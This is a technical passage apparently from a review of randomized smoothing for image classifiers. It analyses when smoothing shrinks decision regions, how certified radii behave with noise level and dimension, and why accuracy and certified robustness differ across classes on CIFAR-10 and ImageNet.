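Swartz and Yip (2017), in *Convergence of Diffusion Generated Motion to Motion by Mean Curvature*, show that for two regions separated by a smooth boundary, a single smoothing step differs from true mean-curvature motion by at most an amount of order σ³, while the boundary itself moves by an amount of order σ². This holds for a fixed boundary as σ becomes small. At σ = 0.25, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 13.9. It therefore averages over any bends much smaller than that, and the curvature at a single point may be of little use for predicting where the smoothed boundary ends up.

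With three or more classes, the angles at which regions meet also matter. Laux and Otto show that under mean-curvature motion with equal surface tensions, three regions are in balance where they meet at 120° each. In a honeycomb where every cell is a separate class, all the walls are flat and all the corners have this angle. Smoothing leaves each wall in place because the two cells beside it are mirror images. So a bounded region, even a convex one, does not have to shrink at every noise level if its neighbours split the remaining votes.

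### Bounded regions with many classes

Mohapatra and colleagues analyze one class at a time, which avoids the problem of rival classes. In a vote among c classes, the winner gets at least 1/c of the votes. The set of points where class A gets at least 1/c of the votes therefore contains A's entire smoothed region, and is usually much larger. If this set is smaller than A's original region, the smoothed region must be smaller than the original too.

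They call a region bounded if it fits inside some ball of finite radius, even if it consists of several separate pieces. By their definition, a bounded region shrinks if the smallest ball that contains it becomes smaller. This measures only how far the region extends, so a crescent-shaped region could shrink while its hollow side filled in, and some images in the hollow would then switch to A.

Since a larger region always gets at least as many votes as a smaller one inside it, the proofs need to consider only the enclosing ball. If R is its radius, the first result for bounded regions, Theorem 3, guarantees shrinkage when

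σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1))

The proof starts from a point on the edge of the ball and encloses the ball in a cylinder whose axis runs from this point through the centre. After noise is added, the point lands in the cylinder only if the noise meets two independent conditions. Its component along the axis must point inward and not overshoot the far end, which happens with probability less than one half. Its length in the other d − 1 directions must also be less than R. Under the condition on σ, the second probability is below 2/c, so the product is below 1/c and the point drops out of the region.

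With two classes, the first condition is enough to keep the share below one half, so a ball shrinks at every noise level. With more classes, the overestimate can grow at first as noise is added. When σ is tiny, A gets slightly less than half the votes just inside or outside the edge of the ball, well above a threshold of 1/10, so the theorem requires a minimum σ.

Theorem 4 guarantees that a ball-shaped region has disappeared by

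σ = R√c / √d

The proof first shows, one coordinate at a time, that A's share of the votes is highest at the centre of the ball. An interval of fixed width captures the most probability from a Gaussian when it is centred on the mean, and this holds in every direction. So if A's share is below 1/c at the centre, it is below 1/c everywhere. A's share at the centre is the probability that the noise is shorter than R.

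The remaining step is to show that this probability is below 1/c at the stated noise level, where R² is 1/c of the average squared length of the noise. If we divide the range from zero to that average into c equal parts, the first part runs from zero to R². The squared length is less likely to fall in this part than in any of the others, so the first part contains less than 1/c of the total probability. Mohapatra and colleagues check low dimensions separately.

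We can compute the exact noise levels for a ball from the distribution of the noise's squared length and see how close the theorems come to these levels. The table uses R = 1 and the threshold 1/c.

| Dimensions | Classes | Shrinks from | Theorem 3 guarantees shrinkage above | Disappears at | Theorem 4 guarantees disappearance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | any σ | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 2 | any σ | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.200 |
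| 3,072 | 2 | any σ | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0.0255 |
| 3,072 | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.057 |

Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that the two-class ball disappears at 0.651 in 3 dimensions and 0.141 in 50, both within about 0.001 of the exact values. They describe their results as tight, but this is hard to accept for more than two classes. In every row, the ball has disappeared by the time Theorem 3 guarantees that it has shrunk at all.

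The looseness comes mostly from the factor √c. In high dimensions, the length of the noise hardly varies, so the share of votes at the ball's centre falls sharply over a narrow range of noise levels. With 3,072 dimensions, it falls from 90% to 10% as σ rises by about 3%. The ball therefore disappears when σ is close to R/√d, whether the winner needs a half, a tenth or a thousandth of the votes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the bound in Theorem 4 is about 31 times too high. The theorems are valid, but they greatly overstate the noise needed to eliminate a ball.

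The number of classes matters even less for certificates, because the standard procedure requires one class to win a majority of the votes. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a region's class may still win by plurality at some points even when no point in the region can be certified.

They also derive a limit on σ that does not depend on dimension. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, all possible images fit in a ball of radius √d/2 around uniform grey. Putting this radius into Theorem 4 with two classes gives a limit of 1/√2, about 0.707. So if a class's region contains only images with valid pixel values, no image in it can receive a certificate at σ = 0.708 or above.

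The true limit is much lower. The exact vanishing level for that ball is about 0.5, and valid images form a cube that fills only a tiny part of the ball. When σ is about 0.14, a noisy copy of the CIFAR-10 image at the cube's centre has an even chance of keeping all 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Any class confined to the cube would lose all its certificates above this noise level. However, noisy copies often have values outside the valid range, and the base classifier classifies those too, so a trained network's decision regions may extend beyond the cube. Whether the limit applies to real networks is therefore an empirical question.

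### Cone-shaped regions

Many decision regions extend indefinitely in some directions but not in others. Mohapatra and colleagues call a region semi-bounded if it is unbounded but lies within some half-space. If a region has a limited extent in a direction v, it shrinks along v when smoothing reduces how far it reaches in that direction.

Their model for such regions is a cone with half-angle θ, measured from the axis to the side. A half-angle of 90° would make it a half-space. Theorem 5 applies to any region that fits inside a cone satisfying

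tan θ < √[(d − 1) / (2c ln(c − 1))]

A decision region enclosed in a cone recedes when the noise is strong enough. The required noise level σ is proportional to the gap between the cone's tip and the point where the region extends furthest toward it. If the region reaches the tip, any amount of noise makes it recede.

The proof takes a point on the cone's axis and groups its noisy copies by how far they move back into the cone. Near the tip, the cone is so thin that fewer than 1/c of the copies stay within its sides. Further back, the cone is wide enough to hold many copies, but few move that far along the axis. The narrowness condition ensures that, even with these few included, the fraction of copies inside the cone stays below 1/c.

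For three standard datasets, Mohapatra and colleagues calculate these maximum half-angles:

| Dataset | Classes | Maximum half-angle |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 76.7° |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 83.2° |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 75.2° |

The ImageNet figure is for images of 256 by 256 pixels. For the usual network input of 224 by 224, the formula gives about 73°.

In 3,072 dimensions, a cone with a half-angle of 83.2° contains fewer than one in ten billion of all directions, because almost every direction is within a few degrees of a right angle to the cone's axis. At its tip, the cone receives the same fraction of the votes, whatever the noise level. The condition seems easier to meet in a two-dimensional drawing, where a cone this wide looks nearly flat.

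The condition is also stricter than necessary. A cone's tip is outside the smoothed region whenever the cone contains less than 1/c of all directions, where c is the number of classes. With ten classes and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, this is true for half-angles up to about 88.7°.

With two classes, ln(c − 1) is zero and the limit on tan θ becomes infinite, so every cone narrower than a half-space recedes. This is again because such a cone contains less than half of all directions. Mohapatra and colleagues claim that, with two classes, any semi-bounded region other than a half-space will shrink, which is slightly too broad. For example, if a half-space has a single dent in its boundary, the boundary far from the dent is practically flat and smoothing barely moves it, so the region reaches as far as before. The theorem does not cover this region because it does not fit inside any cone narrower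 than a half-space.

Smoothing makes the tip of a cone recede by a distance proportional to σ (Theorem 6). A cone looks the same at any magnification around its tip, so doubling σ doubles this distance. Unlike a ball, a cone never disappears, because far enough from the tip it is wide enough to contain most of the noisy samples.

Theorem 7 gives a lower bound on how far the tip recedes per unit of σ:

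√[(d − 1) / (c tan²θ)] × [(d − 1) − 2c tan²θ ln(c − 1)] / [2(d − 1)]

For two classes, this reduces to √[(d − 1)/2] / (2 tan θ). For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, and a half-angle θ of 45°, the tip recedes by at least 19.6σ, or 4.9 at σ = 0.25.

A direct estimate of how far the tip recedes gives a larger figure. Noise moves a point sideways by about σ√(d − 1), and the cone's radius reaches that size at a depth of σ√(d − 1)/tan θ. For a half-angle of 45°, this depth is about 55σ, or 13.9 at σ = 0.25. Even for a half-angle of 83.2°, the tip recedes by about 6.6σ, or 1.65 at the same noise level. This is more than 0.95, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at that level.

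*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) demonstrates the effect in two dimensions, using a small network trained on points arranged around a centre, with one class confined to a narrow wedge. That class's decision region shrank noticeably at σ = 1 and had almost disappeared at σ = 4. The paper also explains that, in a bounded input space, very strong noise brings each class's share of the votes close to its share of the volume, so the smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest region at every point.

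### Why the certified radius rises and then falls

Shrinkage also limits the certified radius of points that keep their class. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated this radius at the centre of a ball-shaped decision region, the last point to lose its class. As σ increases from zero, the radius grows, peaks, and then falls to zero at the σ at which the region vanishes.

They attribute the rise to the factor σ in the certificate formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the fall to the vanishing region. The vanishing region does explain the fall, but the factor σ does not fully explain the rise, because p_A also changes with σ. If the vote shares were known exactly, the radius would start at R and only decrease as σ grows. With very little noise, almost every copy stays inside the ball, and the formula gives nearly the full distance to its edge. The radius rises at first because a finite sample of votes is not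 enough to show that p_A is so close to 1.

The following figures are for a two-class ball with R = 1 in 50 dimensions. The last column assumes a permitted failure probability of 0.001.

| σ | Distance from the centre to the smoothed boundary | Certified radius from the exact vote share | Typical certified radius with 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
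| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Up to about σ = 0.09, the votes are almost always unanimous, so the radius in the last column equals the sampling limit of 3.81σ and grows in proportion to σ. Around σ = 0.10, enough noisy copies fall outside the ball that some votes go to the other class. As σ increases further, the falling vote share determines the radius, which reaches zero at σ = 0.142.

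The second and third columns differ because the certificate must hold even in the worst case, where the decision region is a half-space. At σ = 0.10, an attacker would have to move the centre point by 0.71 to change the answer, but the certified radius is only 0.40, even when computed from the exact vote share.

If the boundary is flat, the certified radius rises with σ but does not then fall to zero, because smoothing leaves the boundary in place. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* plots the certified radius of a point at distance 1 from such a boundary, again with 100,000 votes. The radius starts near zero because of the sampling limit and increases with σ until it is close to the true distance.

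When a decision region is a cone, the certified radius first rises and then falls as the noise level increases. Mohapatra and colleagues compare this radius with the distance to the side of the cone, for a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions. At its peak, the radius is 84% of that distance for a half-angle of 80°, but only 49% for a half-angle of 10°. The radius drops to zero when the tip of the smoothed region recedes past the point, which happens at a lower noise level in the narrower cone.

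The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at the centre shrinks relative to R as the number of dimensions grows, because the ball disappears at a smaller σ while the sampling limit remains 3.81σ. This radius is about 37% of R in 50 dimensions and about 6% in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions.

The best noise level for a class therefore depends on the size of its region, but standard smoothing uses the same σ for every input. Suppose two classes occupy well-separated balls of radius 1 and 2 in 50 dimensions, and a third class fills the space around them. At σ = 0.15, the centre of the larger ball has a certified radius of about 0.57, which would still grow if σ increased. The smaller ball's decision region has already disappeared, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies every input in that ball.

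## Does the shrinking theory describe trained networks?

The easiest part of the theory to check against real networks is the limit of 0.707 that Mohapatra and colleagues derive for regions of valid images. Networks trained on noisy images receive certificates well above this limit.

### The limit for valid images

For CIFAR-10, the corners of the cube of valid images are a distance of 27.7 from uniform grey, and the exact limit on the noise level σ for a ball of that radius is 0.5001.

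Practically every noisy copy of the grey image stays in the ball at σ = 0.45, but fewer than one in a trillion do at σ = 0.55.

If a tenth of the votes is enough to win, the limit from the exact calculation rises only to 0.51. Theorem 4 gives 1.58 for ten classes and 15.8 for ImageNet's 1,000. So with many classes, the theorem would not rule out any noise level in common use, but the exact calculation would rule out some.

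### Certificates above the limit

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at seven noise levels, up to σ = 3.00, and used the same level for training and smoothing. The table gives the networks' average certified radii. The second column is σ√3072, and the last is the ratio of the two averages, which is roughly the accuracy.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Average radius, correctly classified images | Average radius, all images | Share correct |
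|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 27.7 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 1.00 | 55.4 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 1.50 | 83.1 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 2.00 | 110.9 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 3.00 | 166.3 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 18% |

At σ = 1.00, the noise moves an image twice as far as the distance from grey to a corner of the cube. A region confined to the ball around the cube would get less than one vote in 10⁴⁰⁰, even at the ball's centre. Yet the smoothed classifier was right on almost half the test images, and its average certified radius on those was 1.07. It was right on 22% of cats, the class with the lowest accuracy. A class needs at least a tenth of the votes to win, so the decision regions of all ten classes must extend more than 54 from the grey image. The ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues certified at σ = 1.00 lead to the same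 conclusion.

The proof is valid, but its premise is false for these networks, so neither the limit of 0.707 nor the exact value of 0.50 applies to the noise level someone can use with a network trained on noise.

The regions extend so far because of the training data. Cohen and colleagues point out that, at moderately high noise levels, natural images and noisy ones have "virtually disjoint support", so practically no image could belong to both groups. With a training noise level of 1.00, at least 62% of the numbers in a typical training input fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The network learns to label these inputs as cats and ships, so its decision regions have to cover them. If the smoothing noise has the same level, the votes come from the same kind of input the network trained on. More training noise moves both the regions and the limit further out.

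The theory may better describe networks trained only on clean photographs, because their training does not penalize them for misclassifying noisy ones.

### Does the falling average show that regions vanish?

In the table, the average radius over all images peaks between σ = 0.50 and 1.00 and then falls. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this fall to vanishing decision regions, as at the centre of a ball. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because their theory keeps the base classifier fixed as σ rises, whereas each row describes a different network, trained at its own noise level.

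The average radius over all images falls because accuracy falls. Among correctly classified images, it keeps rising, from 0.34 to 1.80. This doesn't refute the theory either, since the images that remain correct under heavy noise are presumably the easiest ones. Relative to the noise, the average radius for correctly classified images drops from 2.8σ to 0.6σ, so the winning class's lead in the vote narrows a great deal. But heavy noise also hides the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which would reduce accuracy and vote shares whatever the shape of the regions. The averages don't distinguish this effect from the effect of shrinking regions.

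A trained network could also have cone-shaped regions and still earn the certificates in the table. A cone with a half-angle of 83.2°, the widest that Theorem 5 covers for CIFAR-10, can contain most of an image's noisy copies at σ = 1.00 if its tip is about 6.6 from the image. However, such a cone contains fewer than one in ten billion directions, so ten of them, one per class, could not fill the input space. At least one class must therefore have a region that no such cone contains. Mohapatra and colleagues didn't measure the shapes of their networks' regions, so it is unknown how many classes meet the theorem's condition.

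### Keeping the noisy copies valid

If the trouble is that noisy copies leave the cube, the simplest remedy to try is clipping each noisy value to the range from 0 to 1 before the network classifies the copy. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, confirm that a fixed step of this kind leaves the usual guarantee intact, because the clipping becomes part of the base classifier.

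Clipping also changes the base classifier's decision regions. If a region contains an image with a pixel value of 1, it now also contains every input that differs from that image only in having a larger value at that pixel. The region is therefore unbounded, so the limit for bounded regions no longer applies.

The alternative is to discard invalid copies and count votes only among the rest. This is riskier, because the usual proof concerns a class's share of all noisy copies. Suppose the classifier discards nine copies out of ten, and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes. That class has only 9% of all the copies. When an attacker shifts the image, the fraction of copies kept can also change, and the proof does not account for this.

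Khilji and colleagues show that the usual formula still holds if the set of retained inputs is convex. Their result covers the cube of valid pixel values, which is convex. Because the cube restricts each pixel value separately, a program can draw each one directly from a Gaussian cut off at 0 and 1. Generating noisy copies and discarding the invalid ones would be impractical, since a noisy copy of the grey CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 has about one chance in 10⁶² of being entirely valid.

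This would guarantee that the base classifier receives only inputs with valid pixel values, but it would not prevent shrinkage, because very strong noise in a bounded space still favours the class with the largest volume.

The restriction also hides more of the image at high noise levels. At σ = 1.00, the noisy copies of a black pixel average 0.46 and those of a white pixel average 0.54, each with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The difference between black and white is less than a third of a standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation under ordinary Gaussian noise.

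For sets that are not convex, the usual formula can give a radius that is much too large. Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single number as the input and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which count as class 0, and copies above 1, which count as class 1. At the point −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the kept copies, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the classes tie at 0, which is only 0.1 away. They also prove that, for filters in general, the shares among kept copies do not guarantee any positive radius. A valid certificate can instead use each class's share of all copies, including the discarded ones.

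The set of images that look like real photographs is not convex, because the average of two photographs usually looks like a blurry double exposure. The convexity argument therefore applies if we keep only copies with valid pixel values, but not if we keep only copies that look realistic.

In their experiments, filtering reduced the number of certificates. One filter, at σ = 0.25, kept only noisy copies whose projection onto a chosen direction fell in one of two bands. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, their best valid method certified 892 correctly classified images at radius 0.2 and 381 at radius 0.5, compared with 948 and 529 for ordinary smoothing.

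Khilji and colleagues also tested a filter released by another team, which keeps a copy only if the network's top class probability exceeds 0.9. The released method applied the usual formula to the surviving votes and appeared to certify 60% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5. A valid method certified 32%, compared with 39% for ordinary smoothing. In a selected group of 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases where the predicted class changed inside the supposedly safe radius. Neither filter corresponds to the cube of valid pixel values, so these results don't show how well that restriction would work.

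### What a smaller bounding ball leaves out

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, object that a region can shrink by Mohapatra and colleagues' definition and still extend outside the original region. For example, a crescent can shrink in this sense while its hollow fills in.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let class A occupy the intervals from −1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, with class B everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, A gets 80% of the votes at 0, and the smoothed classifier assigns the whole gap between the intervals to A. A's outer edges move inward to about ±0.97. A's region has shrunk by the definition, since the smallest interval that contains it is shorter, but its total length has grown from 1.8 to 1.94. Test inputs of class B in the gap would now be misclassified.

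Pal and Sulam also criticize the theory for comparing the smoothed classifier with the base classifier rather than with the correct labels. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is hard to derive from geometry, and use the mismatch between the two classifiers' regions as an approximation. However, a mismatch can be an improvement. If the base classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, and the smoothed classifier's cat region excludes that photograph, accuracy may rise.

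Mohapatra and colleagues also claim too much when they say that a smaller region implies a higher misclassification rate "for sure". This follows only if the error rate is defined by volume, as in their analysis, because the lost part of a region may contain few test images.

Another gap between the theory and accuracy is that a class can pass the theorems' voting threshold without winning the vote. In a ten-class vote, a class with 20% is above the threshold but can still lose to one with 30%. The theorems can therefore show that points drop out of a region, but not that any point stays in it.

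The theory follows one class at a time, which is an important limitation for explaining accuracy gaps between classes, because every point that one class loses goes to another. At least one class must have an unbounded region, since bounded regions cannot fill an infinite space. Predicting which classes lose accuracy and which gain it would require knowing the shapes of all the regions, how they meet, and where the test images lie.

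### Separate limits that depend on dimension

Several results from 2020 also show that smoothing has trouble in high dimensions, but they mostly concern other ways to measure the size of an attack. The ℓp distance raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 2, this is the straight-line distance. As p increases, the largest changes count for more, and the limiting case, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one number in the input.

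Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider noise of any distribution that guarantees robustness within ℓp radius ε for every possible base classifier. If p is greater than 2, the average squared noise in 99% of the pixels must be at least a constant times

d^(1−2/p) × ε²(1 − δ)/δ²

where δ is the winning class's lead over the runner-up. For ℓ∞ the first factor is d, so the required standard deviation grows with √d. For ℓ2 the exponent is zero, and the formula would not depend on dimension.

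An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can change every number in an image by 8 brightness levels. A change that large has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on an ImageNet image. With 100,000 votes, an ℓ2 certificate has a radius of at most 3.81σ, so covering the attack takes Gaussian noise with σ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet. The ImageNet value is more than three times the full range from black to white.

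Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise must eventually overwhelm the useful information in high-dimensional images. This follows less directly for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are similar. Reducing a 224-by-224 image to 32 by 32 averages 49 pixels into one and lowers the noise from 3.2 to 0.46. The smaller image is no noisier than the CIFAR-10 image, although it has lost fine detail.

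*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Aounon Kumar and colleagues, shows that when p is greater than 2 and the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the largest certifiable radius falls in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). It also shows that other noise of this kind scales with dimension essentially no better than Gaussian noise. According to a survey by Anderson and colleagues, Greg Yang and colleagues studied the best noise distributions for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in the same year. Mohapatra and colleagues group all three works as impossibility results on the trade-off between accuracy and certification.

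A later bound does cover ℓ2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result by Wu and colleagues that limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and concludes that the certified radius shrinks as d grows. This is misleading for Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, because the ball's radius grows as about σ√d. The two factors cancel and leave a limit of roughly 5σ in any high dimension, which is above what 100,000 votes can certify.

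The shrinking result is different because it already applies to ℓ2 certificates with Gaussian noise and depends on the shape of a decision region. A ball of fixed radius vanishes at a noise level proportional to 1/√d, but a half-space never shrinks. The results of Blum and Kumar and their colleagues limit what smoothing can guarantee for every base classifier, so they give no reason to expect one class to lose more accuracy than another.

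## How uneven does accuracy become across classes?

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the most and least accurate classes grows from 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00, even though the base classifiers were trained with the same noise. When a network has been trained only on clean images, smoothing it at σ = 0.50 reduces accuracy to zero on at least eight of the ten classes, while accuracy on one class is 98%. These two results probably have different causes.

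### Networks trained on the smoothing noise

Mohapatra and colleagues calculated each class's accuracy at the same seven noise levels as the certified radii. The last column of the table gives the best class's odds of a correct answer divided by the worst class's. For example, a class with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1 and a class with 50% accuracy has odds of 1 to 1, so the ratio is 4.

| σ | Lowest class-wise accuracy | Highest class-wise accuracy | Class gap (points) | Odds ratio |
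|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 | 6.1 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 | 10 |
| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 51.4 | 15 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 | 20 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 | 57 |

Accuracy is lowest for cats at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00. The class with the highest accuracy may change from automobiles to ships because strong noise hides outlines and textures but not the average colour of large areas, and many photographs of ships are mostly sea and sky.

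In their text, Mohapatra and colleagues give slightly different figures for σ = 1.00, with 22% for cats and 68% for ships. The table's figures are averages, probably of the best class in each run, whichever it was, which would make them at least as high as the average for any single class. The lowest accuracy varied a lot at σ = 0.25 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

From σ = 1.50, accuracy on the worst class falls below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the smoothed classifier almost never recognizes that class. This can happen even if the base classifier still sometimes recognizes it, because the smoothed classifier outputs only the most common label among the noisy copies of an image. Suppose the base classifier labels noisy copies of a typical cat image "dog" 35% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time, and noisy copies of a typical dog image "dog" 40% of the time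 and "cat" 25% of the time. Its accuracy is 30% on the noisy cats and 40% on the noisy dogs, but the smoothed classifier labels both images "dog" and so gets every typical cat wrong.

Whether the classes become more unequal as σ rises depends on the measure. The gap between the best and worst classes, in percentage points, peaks at σ = 1.00 and then narrows because the best class loses accuracy too. The ratio of the best class's accuracy to the worst's grows from 1.4 at σ = 0.12 to 34 at σ = 3.00, but the ratio of the worst class's error rate to the best's falls from 4.9 to 1.7.

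The odds ratio is useful here because it treats right and wrong answers symmetrically. It stays between 6 and 7 up to σ = 0.50, as it would if noise reduced the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in the best and worst classes. The same reduction lowers a weak class's accuracy by more points. Halving the odds takes a class from 93% to about 88%, but it takes one at 68% down to about 51%. So up to σ = 0.50, the gap can widen without noise reducing the worst class's odds by a larger factor. Above that level, the worst class loses more accuracy than an equal reduction in odds would produce, although the ratio of 57 at σ = 3.00 is very imprecise because it depends on an accuracy of 1.2% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

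An accuracy gap between classes matters to people who rely on the classifier, even if it follows from a uniform loss of odds. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calls the disparity a serious fairness issue that researchers must address before smoothing can be fully used in practice.

### Networks trained only on clean images

Mohapatra and colleagues also applied smoothing to networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained without noise, to check whether smoothing alone produces an accuracy gap between classes. They ranked the classes by accuracy and reported five points in the ranking. For CIFAR-10, the lower and upper quartiles are the classes with the third-lowest and eighth-lowest accuracy.

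| Dataset | σ | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 78% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0% | 8% | 15% | 24% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 14% | 66% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.12 | 0% | 36% | 52% | 66% | 96% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 82% |
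| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

At σ = 0.50, the CIFAR-10 classifier's overall accuracy must be between 10% and 20%. Its 98% accuracy on one class does not reflect any ability to recognize that class. A classifier that labeled every image "frog" would get 100% on frogs and 0% on everything else.

ImageNet accuracy falls more slowly, as expected at a higher resolution. For this dataset, the quartiles are more informative than the extremes because each class has 50 validation images. One image changes its class's accuracy by two percentage points, so which of the 1,000 classes comes first or last depends partly on luck.

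Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that smoothing produces biased predictions even when the network is trained without noise. The table supports this, but nobody would smooth such a network in practice, since Lecuyer and colleagues had already found that certified accuracy was close to zero without noisy training. The networks trained on noise better reflect what a user would experience. At σ = 0.50, their accuracy on the worst class was 42%.

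### Certified accuracy by class

The same classes also do badly on certified robustness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10 and charted each class's certified error at several attack sizes. Cats and dogs had high error with and without an attack, while cars and ships had relatively low error.

In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured two sets of existing CIFAR-10 networks as a baseline for a new training method. Cohen and colleagues had trained one set on noisy images. Hadi Salman and colleagues had trained the other on noisy images with adversarial changes aimed at the smoothed classifier. The table gives certified accuracy for all classes together and for the worst class.

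| σ | Radius | Noisy training, overall | Noisy training, worst class | Adversarial training, overall | Adversarial training, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 71.4% | 38% | 75.4% | 46% |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 58.6% | 26% | 69.0% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% | 32% | 63.4% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 42.8% | 20% | 50.0% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 41.4% | 14% | 45.4% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 23.4% | 2% | 31.0% | 2% |

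Adversarial training raised overall certified accuracy at radius 1.00 by almost eight points but did not improve it for the worst class. At that radius, the classifier certifies almost a third of all images but practically none from one class in ten.

These results come from only 50 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two points. The sampling error is about seven points for an accuracy of 38% and five points for 14%. Taking the lowest of ten uncertain figures also tends to make the worst class look worse than it is. But the 27-point difference at σ = 0.50 and radius 0.50 is too large for these effects to explain.

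Jin and colleagues also tested Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. They chose the class on which the base model had originally performed worst, then certified 50 of its images. The class's certified accuracy was 26% at radius zero and 2% at radius 0.15, compared with 64.8% and 37.2% overall.

Robustness can also differ between groups of people within a dataset. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) used certified radii to estimate how far correctly classified images lie from a decision boundary. One of their datasets was UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race, on which they trained networks to predict age. People aged 40 to 60 and people labelled Black tended to be less robustly classified than others in every network. Children up to 15 and people labelled Asian tended to be more robustly classified.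 For people aged 15 to 25 and over 60, the direction of the difference depended on the network. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the trained model contribute to these disparities.

The study by Nanda and colleagues provides less evidence on whether smoothing causes the disparities. Adversarial attacks on the unsmoothed networks revealed similar patterns in the face data, so smoothing can't be the only source. Certificates are also a fairly poor guide to the robustness of the original network. Nanda and colleagues tested them on logistic regression, where the exact distance to the decision boundary can be calculated. Across 151 groups in five datasets, certificates correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 101 cases. Two attack methods were each right in 125 cases, and random guessing would be right in about 75. They warn against giving much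 weight to comparisons between certificates and attacks, because smoothing changes the model before its robustness is measured.

### Cats are hard without smoothing too

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, both without smoothing. After ordinary training, error on unperturbed images was highest for cats (11.3%), dogs (10.0%), birds (6.4%) and deer (6.1%). After adversarial training, the same four classes had the highest error, at 34.8%, 26.9%, 23.3% and 20.8% respectively. Cars had the lowest error both times, at 1.8% after ordinary training and 6.1% after adversarial training.

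They describe the differences under ordinary training as negligible and argue that adversarial training creates a severe disparity. Both claims hold in percentage points, but error roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the odds ratio between the two classes rose only from 7.0 to 8.2. For the unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network in Mohapatra and colleagues' second table, the ratio between the best and worst classes is 6.8, almost the same as for the noise-trained networks at σ = 0.12. The close agreement is partly luck, since these are different networks, but it suggests that much of the gap at low noise levels was already present and was hard to see because accuracy was high on every class.

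Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of why robust training might do more than reveal existing differences. They consider two classes, one more spread out than the other, and a classifier with a flat boundary. Suppose each input is a single number. The compact class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the lowest average error is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class.

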